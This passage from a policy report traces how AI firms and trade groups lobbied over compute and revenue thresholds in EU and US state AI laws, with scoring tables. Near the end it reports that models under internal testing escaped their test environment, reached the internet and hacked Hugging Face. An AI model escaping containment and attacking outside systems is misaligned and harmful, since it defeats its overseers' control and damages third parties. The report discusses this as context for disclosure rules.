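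Two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, although governments and experts had urged one. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. The Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act on the figure by December 2026.

The table scores the requests that concerned scope. The trade associations have no entry for distance from the line, because their members differ.

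| Who and when | Request | Kind of change | Direction | Near the line? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA, May 2025 | Define general-purpose models by risky capabilities instead of compute | Metric | Narrower | – | Commission kept compute and raised the lower line to 10^23 |
| Microsoft, June 2025 | Raise 10^25 to 10^26 | Number | Narrower | Unknown | No change found |
| Microsoft, June 2025 | Leave out compute spent on synthetic data | What counts | Narrower | Unknown | Commission still counts it |
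| Microsoft, June 2025 | Stop adding base-model and modification compute | What counts | Narrower | Unknown | Commission adopted a one-third test for modifiers |
| Microsoft, June 2025 | Optional capability test | Metric | Narrower | Unknown | Compute presumption remains |
| Microsoft, June 2025 | Exclude licences like Llama 4's from the open-source exemption | Exemptions | Wider | Unknown | Not established |
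| Bitkom, June 2025 | Review the thresholds regularly | Number | Unclear | – | Review listed as a priority for 2026 |
| Meta, October 2025 | Remove all rules for general-purpose models | All of them | Narrower | Yes | Chapter V remains in force |

Microsoft and Meta are the only leading developers in the table, and their requests do not establish the views of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI or Mistral. A firm's silence is also ambiguous. The Commission has left the threshold at 10^25 while the number of models above it grows, so a firm that wanted a low threshold to burden its rivals had no need to ask for one. Firms that wanted a higher threshold had to ask officials for it, so they are the most likely to have left a written record.

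## What did firms ask California to change in SB 1047?

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold ten times the 10^25 FLOP that the EU had settled on two months earlier. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write a safety protocol before training, test whether each model could cause a catastrophe, keep the ability to shut it down, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

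SB 1047's penalties were much larger than the compliance costs estimated for the EU. According to a June summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the attorney general could seek up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. If that cost were $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. So a large firm had a financial reason to lobby over who was covered.

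### From a performance test to a cost test

The March version covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or with enough compute that one would expect it to match, on standard benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Better algorithms let developers reach the 2024 standard with less compute each year, so the second test would have covered more models over time.

Trade associations criticized both tests. On 26 March, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on behalf of a coalition that included CCIA, TechNet and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA). The Chamber said there was "little to no certainty" about what the performance test covered and predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. SIIA (2024) and its partners repeated these criticisms in May.

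By 5 June the bill no longer had a performance test. It covered only models that exceeded 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, at average market cloud computing prices when training began. The coalition's letters had criticised the old test without proposing a new one. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Wiener said he had listened to people in the technology industry and amended the bill to ensure it applied only to major AI labs. Industry complaints therefore probably influenced the change, but the $100 million figure cannot be traced to one firm.

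The new cost test raises the effective compute threshold as computing gets cheaper, even if nobody revises the law, whereas the performance test would have lowered it. Suppose 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million and the price of computing then halves. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost $75 million, and the law would not cover it.

### Modified models and the power to revise

When a company fine-tuned another developer's model, meaning it trained the finished model further on new data, the original developer stayed responsible for the result below a certain compute threshold. Above it, the company that did the fine-tuning became responsible. The June version of the bill set the threshold at 25 per cent of the compute used to train the original model. The Assembly committee replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

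The Assembly committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee the safety of a model that another company had fine-tuned with just less compute than would make that company responsible for it. OpenAI had told customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). According to leaked specifications, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. So a model's behaviour could change long before responsibility passed to the company fine-tuning it.

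The committee also gave a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, the power to change both compute figures by regulation from 2027, but left changes to the $100 million cost test to the legislature. The division could move the figures either way, since the committee's analysis considered that a 10^25 model might prove dangerous and a 10^26 model harmless. Lowering the main threshold would have had little effect, however, because a 10^25 run cost around $10 million at the time and the cost test would still have excluded it.

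| Version | New models covered | Fine-tuned models | Who could revise the figures | Whose request came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | Covered, on the trade coalition's reading | Legislature | – |
| 30 April | The same | The same | Legislature, with guidance from the Frontier Model Division by July 2026 | The coalition's March letter, though SIIA said the changes met none of its concerns |
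| 5 June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | New model if fine-tuning exceeds 25% of original compute | As in April | The coalition's attack on the performance test |
| 18 June, committee text | As on 5 June | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | The Division, from 2027, for compute only | The committee's own proposal |
| August, final | As on 5 June | Over $10 million and over 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Government Operations Agency | Anthropic's July letter, in part |

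The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that Wiener had also agreed to delete the words "in 2024" from the basic 10^26 test because an earlier round of drafting had left them there by mistake. This correction did not need an outside request.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic made the most detailed requests. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "Support If Amended". It did not support the bill as written but promised to do so if legislators accepted all its changes.

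Two of those changes concerned scope. The company accepted 10^26 FLOP and $100 million as the starting point and called a safety protocol a reasonable burden for any company that could afford such a model. It then asked the legislature to let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold after public consultation, to "further narrow the scope of covered models". It did not propose a power to lower the threshold, but the cost test already made lowering the compute figure almost pointless. More significantly, the request would apparently have let the agency raise the dollar figure too, a change the committee had reserved for legislators.

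Anthropic's other request on scope was to set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. This could be higher or lower than the committee's threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs $30 million at $100 million per 10^26 FLOP. For a $100 million model, Anthropic's threshold would have been $10 million, so a company that spent $20 million on fine-tuning would have taken over responsibility from the original developer. For a $1 billion model, the threshold would have been $100 million, and the same company would not have taken over responsibility. Anthropic said that fine-tuning on this scale was rare and that its proposal would confine the duties to larger, better-resourced companies.

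Most of the letter was about the duties the bill would impose. Anthropic wanted developers to publish a safety protocol but thought the state should not decide what went into it. It asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, narrower protection for whistleblowers, and no references to perjury. It also wanted to delete two sections that reached beyond model developers. One required cloud companies to collect information about customers who bought very large amounts of computing power. The other required uniform public prices for access to covered models and large computing clusters, which might have helped smaller customers bargain with the big suppliers. Anthropic objected that the pricing requirement had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and could have unintended market effects.

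Anthropic's main objection on enforcement was that the state could sue for large penalties before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. It proposed limiting suits before harm to developers that failed to produce or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Under its proposal, after a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer could share liability even if someone else had misused its model.

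The Appropriations Committee accepted a good part of this in mid-August. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* attributed the amendments to Anthropic's suggestions. Legislators removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, limited fines for carelessness to cases where it had led to critical harm. In other cases the state could seek only a court order. They also adopted the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, but required fine-tuning to meet the existing compute threshold as well, and left out the 10 per cent alternative. Because 3 × 10^25 FLOP then cost about $30 million, the $10 million threshold would have made no difference until computing prices fell by two-thirds.

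The power to revise the thresholds moved to the Government Operations Agency, as Anthropic had proposed. But the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* describes it as a power to revise the definition of a covered model, with ambiguous guidance, so it apparently was not limited to raising the threshold.

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain. It still objected to mandatory audits and to the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and it noted that the committee had not met some of its requests, such as the longer reporting period. It no longer asked for any change to the thresholds. Amodei told the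 governor that the bill would affect Anthropic and other large labs "while largely exempting smaller players".

The letter also contains the best evidence in this episode that a firm wanted to burden its rivals. Anthropic listed as a benefit that the bill would make every covered company adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it. It noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had such policies, while some companies had none and others had been vague. A law that makes competitors do what a firm already does costs that firm comparatively little. But Anthropic spent most of its July letter trying to make the law cheaper for every covered company, and a firm hoping to impose heavy fixed costs would have supported keeping the Division and its powers. Those competitors could also afford a $100 million training run.

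### Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk

Google registered its position as "Oppose Unless Amended", Meta registered "concerns" and IBM opposed the bill outright, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, which took the list from the Assembly Judiciary Committee. Google warned in its letter to lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The published quotations do not show which amendments would have ended Google's opposition, so its formal position does not show where it wanted the threshold.

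Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June that no benchmarks existed for the required safety tests and that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta releases its Llama models for others to download and modify, and it feared liability for what those people did with them. A higher threshold would have solved this problem only for models below it, and Meta was presumably planning larger ones.

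OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August, the same day as Anthropic's letter to Newsom. OpenAI (2024) argued that models with national-security implications were a matter for the federal government, that federal policy would foster innovation better than a patchwork of state laws, and that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It did not ask to change any threshold. It also praised President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the same 10^26 figure for its reporting duty, so OpenAI probably did not object to the number itself. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

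Elon Musk was the only head of a major AI developer to endorse the bill plainly. His company xAI was a newcomer, but the law would soon have applied to it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 model was well above the threshold within months of the veto. Musk therefore cannot have endorsed the bill to avoid regulatory burdens. The duties might have hurt his larger competitors, but they would have hurt xAI in much the same way. He may have believed in regulation, since he had signed an open letter in 2023 asking every lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. His endorsement is not evidence of which threshold xAI preferred.

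The scoring rule assigns no threshold score to support for or opposition to a whole bill, which excludes Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk. The scored requests are listed below.

| Who and when | Request | Kind of change | Direction | Near the line? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade coalition, March to August 2024 | Objection to defining covered models by size | Metric | Unclear, since it proposed no substitute | – | Performance test dropped, compute kept |
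| Anthropic, July 2024 | Start at 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Number | Keep | Yes, by its own account | Kept |
| Anthropic, July 2024 | Let an agency raise the threshold | Number | Narrower | Yes | Agency could revise the definition |
| Anthropic, July 2024 | Fine-tuning line at $10 million or 10% of original cost | What counts | Unclear, depends on the original model | No, its own models stay covered | $10 million adopted, with a compute test |

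### Who would have paid

SB 1047's duties would have fallen directly on the market leaders, although investors and start-ups that campaigned against the bill called it a scheme by those companies to build a regulatory moat. In June, the Assembly committee considering the bill estimated that the threshold was about ten times the compute of any existing model. The duties would have begun with the next generation, and only a few companies had $100 million to spend on training one model. Transformer noted that no large technology company had publicly supported the bill, and that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against it or belonged to associations that did.

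Google, Microsoft and Amazon had a further reason to object because they sell cloud computing, and the bill also covered operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 FLOP per second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would take just under 12 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. Its operator would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, assess whether they meant to do so, and be able to shut the job down. CCIA (2024), whose members include large cloud providers, objected to these duties in its request for a veto. Nobody asked for a different cluster threshold in the letters.

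The cost test also tended to favour followers. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a research group that is generally sceptical of regulation, the bill penalised companies for the size of their investment, since a developer would stay regulated permanently while computing costs fell rapidly for its competitors. If one company spent $110 million on a model and a rival repeated the same training run after prices had fallen by 20 per cent, the rival would pay $88 million and have no duties under the bill, even though both models used the same compute. A leading company that wanted to use regulation to hold back competitors would be unlikely to design the law this way.

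The bill might still have raised start-ups' costs indirectly. Many build on models that larger companies release for free, and Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* quotes critics who worried that liability would stop Meta and others from releasing them. Start-ups would then have had to buy access to closed models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell. This is the most plausible way the bill could have protected leading firms, but two of the three opposed it. Anthropic wanted developers to share liability for misuse by others, which would have fallen harder on a company that gives its models away than on one that can monitor its users. But the bill already contained a broader version of that liability, and Anthropic asked legislators to reduce it.

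The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, made a different moat argument to the committee. It said the bill's special treatment of models built on existing ones would lead fewer companies to train new models from scratch and would entrench the largest incumbents. This is true for newcomers that spend over $100 million on their own model, but the bill left all other newcomers free to train whatever they liked. According to *Support for SB 1047*, a page of endorsements on the campaign's website, the smaller developer Imbue supported the bill even though it expected that it might be covered one day.

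The firms' positions fit a desire to avoid regulatory burdens better than a desire to keep out competitors. Most of the fight, though, was over duties and liability rather than the threshold, perhaps because no firm yet had a covered model. Raising the threshold to 10^27 operations would only have delayed the duties for a company planning larger models, while a veto would remove them.

### Newsom's objection to a size-based threshold

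In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the central question was whether to regulate by the cost and computation behind a model or by "the system's actual risks". He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

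The first complaint is a reason to cover more models, but the second is a reason to exempt many uses of the largest ones. Newsom did not propose a threshold that would do either, and he accepted that California might need to act without Congress. The state enacted a narrower law the following year.

In March, six months before Newsom's veto, CalChamber and its partner trade associations wrote that "smaller and/or less performant models" could present much greater risks than large ones. SIIA and the others sent the same sentence to the Senate Appropriations Committee in May. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which the coalition sent to the Assembly in August, criticized the bill for focusing on "computing power and cost rather than capability". These arguments closely resemble the veto message, but Newsom did not credit the coalition, and academics and investors were also pressing him.

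No individual AI developer is on record making this argument in California. Anthropic accepted a size-based threshold in both letters, and OpenAI did not discuss one. The published extracts from Google's and Meta's letters cover other subjects, although Google had told EU negotiators the previous autumn that FLOP counts were an unsuitable criterion. Most of these companies belonged to associations that opposed the bill, and some may have been content to let those associations make the argument.

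The coalition's conduct weakens its claim that it was worried about small models. In August it complained that developers could still build dangerous models that were cheaper and more efficient. The bill's March version had a test that covered more efficient models if they performed as well as a 10^26 model, but the coalition attacked it as vague. Because the test measured general performance, even a clearer version would have missed a small model specialised in, say, designing pathogens. But the coalition never proposed wording that would have covered either kind of model.

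## What did firms ask for on SB 53 and the state laws that followed it?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Senator Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. The bill dealt mainly with disclosure, requiring developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It would not create new liability for harm or tell developers which tests to run. Even so, Wiener changed the definition of a covered developer twice between July and September 2025.

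### How the revenue test got in

In early July, SB 53 defined a "large developer" solely as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes amendments that Wiener had accepted. One would also require a large developer to have had more than $100 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The committee wanted to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups".

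The committee credited the figure to Anthropic. On 7 July Anthropic had published its own proposal for a transparency law that would exempt smaller developers. Its example cutoffs were about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. The committee took only the revenue figure. A start-up that has raised billions and sells almost nothing could meet the spending test but not the revenue test, so the committee's choice favored Anthropic's best-funded young competitors.

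The exemption did not directly affect Anthropic, whose revenue was already above the cutoff. It also spared very few companies at the time, because only a company with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend and less than $100 million in revenue would have gained. The text of 8 July stated that 10^26 FLOP "captures only highly resourced developers", those spending hundreds of millions of dollars, although the committee's amendments deleted that finding.

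The compute test stayed the same. It already counted later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and another 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would have exceeded the threshold.

### The September amendments

Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September, a week before the deadline for passing it. In its second analysis titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the changes since July as steps "to address opposition concerns".

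| | Text of 8 July | After the July hearing | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 FLOP, with later modifications counted | The same | The same |
| Revenue test | None | Over $100 million, for any duty | Over $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
| A large developer's smaller models | Covered, unless it explained why it left them out | The same | Not covered |
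| Who could revise the definition | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| Outside audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |

The new revenue test reduced the duties of some small companies and added duties for others. Under the July version, a developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP and $300 million in revenue would have had every duty in the bill. The September version required it only to file incident reports and publish a short transparency report. A developer with a model above the same threshold but $50 million in revenue would have had no duties under the July version, and the September version gave it the same two. Wiener told the committee that companies under $500 million would still have to disclose "basic high level safety details", according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters.

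Large developers gained more from the exclusion of their smaller models. Under the July text, a company above the threshold had to consider every model it trained on a broad dataset for general use, and explain any exclusions in its published protocol. After September, only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP counted. The maximum fine also fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

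The committee did not record who asked for each concession, but it reprinted several letters, and some of the changes match them. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was subject to the law, and Wiener removed that power. The coalition had also objected that the whistleblower protections counted contractors as employees. It suggested a separate category that would still cover both groups, but Wiener removed contractors altogether. He also let developers rely on their existing model cards, the fact sheets they publish with a model, for transparency reports, as the coalition wanted.

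The two best-known changes are harder to trace. None of the reprinted letters contains a request for a $500 million revenue test, and the coalition disliked any test of company size. The audit duty entered the bill after the coalition wrote its July letter. Wiener said he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration" on the September text. Politico reported apparent input from OpenAI and others, in a story KQED linked to. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that Wiener later seemed unfamiliar with some of the revisions. The $500 million figure therefore probably came out of private talks. It relieved only companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million of any duties, so OpenAI did not need it for itself.

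### The Chamber of Commerce and the "large developer"

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. In July the coalition wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". It objected that the bill covered large developers "to the exclusion of other developers of models with advanced capabilities", and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build an influential and potentially risky model. They repeated this objection in September, after Wiener had raised the revenue test, and quoted the governor's experts, who had also warned against tests of company size.

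At face value, this is what the regulatory-moat argument predicts. Associations that represent large technology companies complained that a California safety law did not cover small competitors, and argued that it should. CCIA's European arm made a similar objection to size tests in Brussels, but there it wanted large companies to get the same relief as small ones.

The coalition's other requests don't fit the reading that it wanted to burden small rivals, because they would have reduced the requirements for everyone. It asked Wiener not to "capture all big foundational models", a change that would have exempted large models without dangerous capabilities, the kind that big companies sell. It wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, less detailed disclosures, and no responsibility for models that other companies had modified. It also warned against stifling innovation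 among developers with fewer resources.

The coalition also suggested that the bill could anticipate national or international benchmarks for model capabilities, but a law that relied on such benchmarks instead of compute would have covered no one until someone agreed on them. The September letter also overstated the exemption for small companies. It described the bill as covering models above 10^26 FLOP only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, but smaller developers of such models still had to publish a basic report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

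The coalition's members did not agree on everything. Its July letter has a heading on "competing viewpoints in industry", which the coalition urged legislators to take seriously "to avoid granting competitive advantages". The items under that heading concern false statements, reporting deadlines, transparency reports, confidentiality and responsibility for modified models. So at least some members expected parts of the bill to favour their competitors, but apparently not the compute threshold.

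The Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill outright, argued almost the reverse, that the safety protocols would be a heavy administrative burden for start-ups. It also objected to a $100 million test of computing cost that was not in the definition of a large developer the committee was considering. The group had apparently carried the test over from an earlier draft. It preferred a threshold based on a model's capabilities and uses, but did not describe one.

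### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the second set of amendments. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. In its announcement, Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. It listed the threshold among the points legislators should build on, along with requiring developers to give more detail about their tests.

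A year earlier, Anthropic had asked California to let an agency raise SB 1047's threshold. Now it worried that the same figure would miss models. In the meantime, the duties had become much lighter, and cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek's had appeared. The remark clearly pointed toward covering more models, but Anthropic proposed no extra test, so how many more is unclear. Even with a lower compute threshold, the revenue test would have limited the heavier duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic is one, so those duties would have covered some of its own smaller models.

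Anthropic also wrote to legislators in support of the bill, and the committee reprinted the letter. Anthropic praised the bill for focusing on large companies and sparing smaller ones, which it considered less likely to build powerful models. It also said the bill would turn what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did into a legal standard for every covered developer. It argued that without a law, developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

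In Salop and Scheffman's terms, Anthropic was asking for a rule that would raise its rivals' costs more than its own, because it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models. But the rivals affected were large developers that did less, or might be tempted to do less later. A start-up with little revenue would have had to produce only a basic report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that he liked the distinction between large and small companies because "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition". The second half of that remark suggests that the moat argument had become a reason for a leading firm to support a size test.

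### OpenAI's letter to the governor

In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. Without naming the bill, he asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or had a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the Code and had agreed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models for national-security risks, so it would have met California's requirements under its own proposal without doing anything more.

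This was a request for an exemption, although Lehane presented it as a way to avoid duplication. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, points out that companies give their safety plans to a European agency in private. SB 53 makes companies publish theirs. An agreement to let a federal body test a model doesn't involve publishing a safety plan either. A company could therefore have met Lehane's condition without making public what SB 53 was meant to reveal.

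Meta had refused to sign the Code the month before, so it would have needed a federal agreement to qualify. But this requirement would have been a weak way to burden a competitor, because Meta could have signed the Code at any time. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers and start-ups from rules that "larger companies are in a better position to bear", whereas a company seeking protection from new entrants would ask for the rules to cover them.

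Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, called the company's stance "very disingenuous". He said OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation, and he suspected its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". One OpenAI employee posted privately that they were concerned by what the company had been putting out. Transformer also noted reports that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democrats, who control California's government.

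Legislators gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. The September text lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that firms can follow to comply with SB 53's incident reporting rules, provided the federal requirements are at least as strict. The EU's Code doesn't qualify because it isn't federal, and a voluntary testing agreement probably doesn't either. The committee did not say whether this clause was a response to Lehane's letter.

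### Google and Meta

Neither Google nor Meta appears in the committee's July or September lists of supporters and opponents of SB 53. The Future of Life Institute lists TechNet's opposition under Google, but this does not show that Google shared TechNet's view of the large-developer test. The coalition's criticism of compute, however, resembles what Google told EU negotiators in 2023.

Meta's position is more surprising, if reported correctly. AllMind's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, a short summary of a TechCrunch interview, lists Meta and Anthropic as supporters of the bill. It attributes the change of mood to the bill's focus on transparency and self-reporting instead of SB 1047's liability provisions. This is plausible, because Meta's complaint in 2024 was about open models and the liability of those who release them. But the summary is second-hand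 evidence and does not show where Meta wanted the threshold.

The table scores requests made before Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The title of KQED's article, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, reflects how much the opposition had already won.

| Who and when | Request | Kind of change | Direction | Near the line? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
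| Anthropic, July 2025 | Exempt developers below about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending | Entity test | Narrower | No | $100 million revenue test added, then raised to $500 million |
| Chamber of Commerce coalition, July and September 2025 | Cover developers of risky models whatever their size | Entity test | Wider | – | Refused |
| Chamber of Commerce coalition, July 2025 | Do not rely on compute | Metric | Unclear | – | Compute kept |
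| OpenAI, August 2025 | Count the EU Code or a federal agreement as compliance | Exemptions | Narrower | Yes | Federal rules only, for incident reports, if at least as strict |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Build on 10^26, which may miss powerful models | Metric or number | Wider, with no test proposed | Yes | Left to the yearly review |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only leading developers in the table, and both wanted to exempt smaller companies. The only request to cover smaller companies came from the trade associations.

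### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had settled on its tests for identifying large developers. The bill identified them by their spending on computing and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The maximum that California adopted in September was $1 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced New York's spending test with California's revenue test.

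The change mattered most to well-funded newcomers. Suppose a start-up spends $150 million on computing, trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and earns $50 million a year. It would have been a large developer under the spending test, but it has only the lighter duties under the final law. New York also appears to have dropped a clause in the earlier bill that covered smaller models trained on the outputs of a large one. That clause could have covered cheap imitations of the leaders' models, so a leader that wanted to hold back followers had good reason to defend both it and the spending test. But the leaders also distil small models from their own large ones, which gave them an equally good reason to welcome the clause's removal.

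The bill texts do not show who asked for these changes. Groups affiliated with Meta opposed the RAISE Act as a whole, so their opposition does not reveal which threshold they preferred. Large developers had an obvious interest in aligning the two states' laws, because a company that sells in both states could then apply one definition and write one set of documents. Lehane had asked for similar consistency in his letter, but he wanted it to come from the federal government and the EU.

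Illinois went further with SB 315, which copied California's compute and revenue tests and restored the outside audit that California had abandoned. OpenAI backed both the New York and Illinois laws, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI calls the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states adopt compatible protections while Congress debates, and those protections eventually become the national standard.

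OpenAI's support for the Illinois law is evidence against the burden-avoidance argument, because a company that cared only about its compliance costs would not back a mandatory audit. It is also weak evidence for the moat argument. The audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it exempts start-ups, and OpenAI would have to pay for an audit itself. The company may have thought an audit worth accepting to get a uniform rule, especially if it expected Congress to use the state laws as a model.

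### OpenAI's request of August 2026

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web, citing Politico, described OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the state to extend the law's rules to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

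The request came after two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment in July, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. None of these incidents triggered SB 53, so that law did not require OpenAI to report the hack, but the company disclosed it anyway. On 3 August, 18 days before OpenAI made its request, Hugging Face's chief executive asked for a law that would force companies to disclose such incidents.

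SB 53 already applied to unreleased models in some respects. It covers developers from the moment they begin training and counts the compute they intend to use, so a company halfway through a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP is already a frontier developer. Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send summaries of those assessments to the state. But the law lacked a suitable definition of an incident. A loss of control or the theft of a model's parameters counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

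The bill's opponents were partly responsible for that gap. The 8 July 2025 text had also counted as an incident a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". The Hugging Face hack might have met that definition if it had caused financial loss. The coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce complained that the definitions of risks and incidents were vague and overbroad, and the committee listed the narrower definition of incidents among the concessions to opponents. In 2026 OpenAI asked legislators to restore a more specific version of something they had removed.

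OpenAI's request comes closest to removing an exemption, since developers in effect had no duty to report most of what a model did before release. It fits none of the five kinds of scope change exactly, and it would have left the 10^26 figure, the counting rules, the metric and the revenue test unchanged. The request would have widened the law's scope, and OpenAI was near the line, because the change would have given it new duties for models it was already training. It would probably have brought in no new companies. Models below 10^26 FLOP would still not have been covered, however good they were at hacking, which is the weakness Anthropic had noticed a year earlier.

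The new duty would have applied to OpenAI and its closest competitors. It is unclear whether it would also have covered frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue. If it had, constant monitoring of training runs might have been a real burden for a small company, and the moat argument would be stronger here than anywhere else in California's record. But The Next Web reported that OpenAI was already rewriting its own safety rules. If those rules would have required the monitoring anyway, a legal duty would have added little to OpenAI's work while requiring its rivals to do the same monitoring.

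Others doubted OpenAI's sincerity. Nathan Calvin, who had followed its lobbying on SB 53, welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers. But he found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now said it had supported the law, which it had backed only after Newsom signed it. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider thought the company could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for restraining them. Brundage wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules. He noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

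OpenAI also risked little by asking when it did, because the legislature was in the last days of its session and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the company could get the changes through. Neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's replied to Politico's questions. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models in training if the amendments failed. It is not established whether legislators had acted on the request by December 2026. The state's yearly review is not an obvious way to revive it, because the review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, while OpenAI's proposal depends mainly on the definition of an incident.

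## What have firms asked for in US federal proposals?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so firms have been free to propose their own rules. Most have asked for a federal system without saying exactly which models or companies it should cover.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

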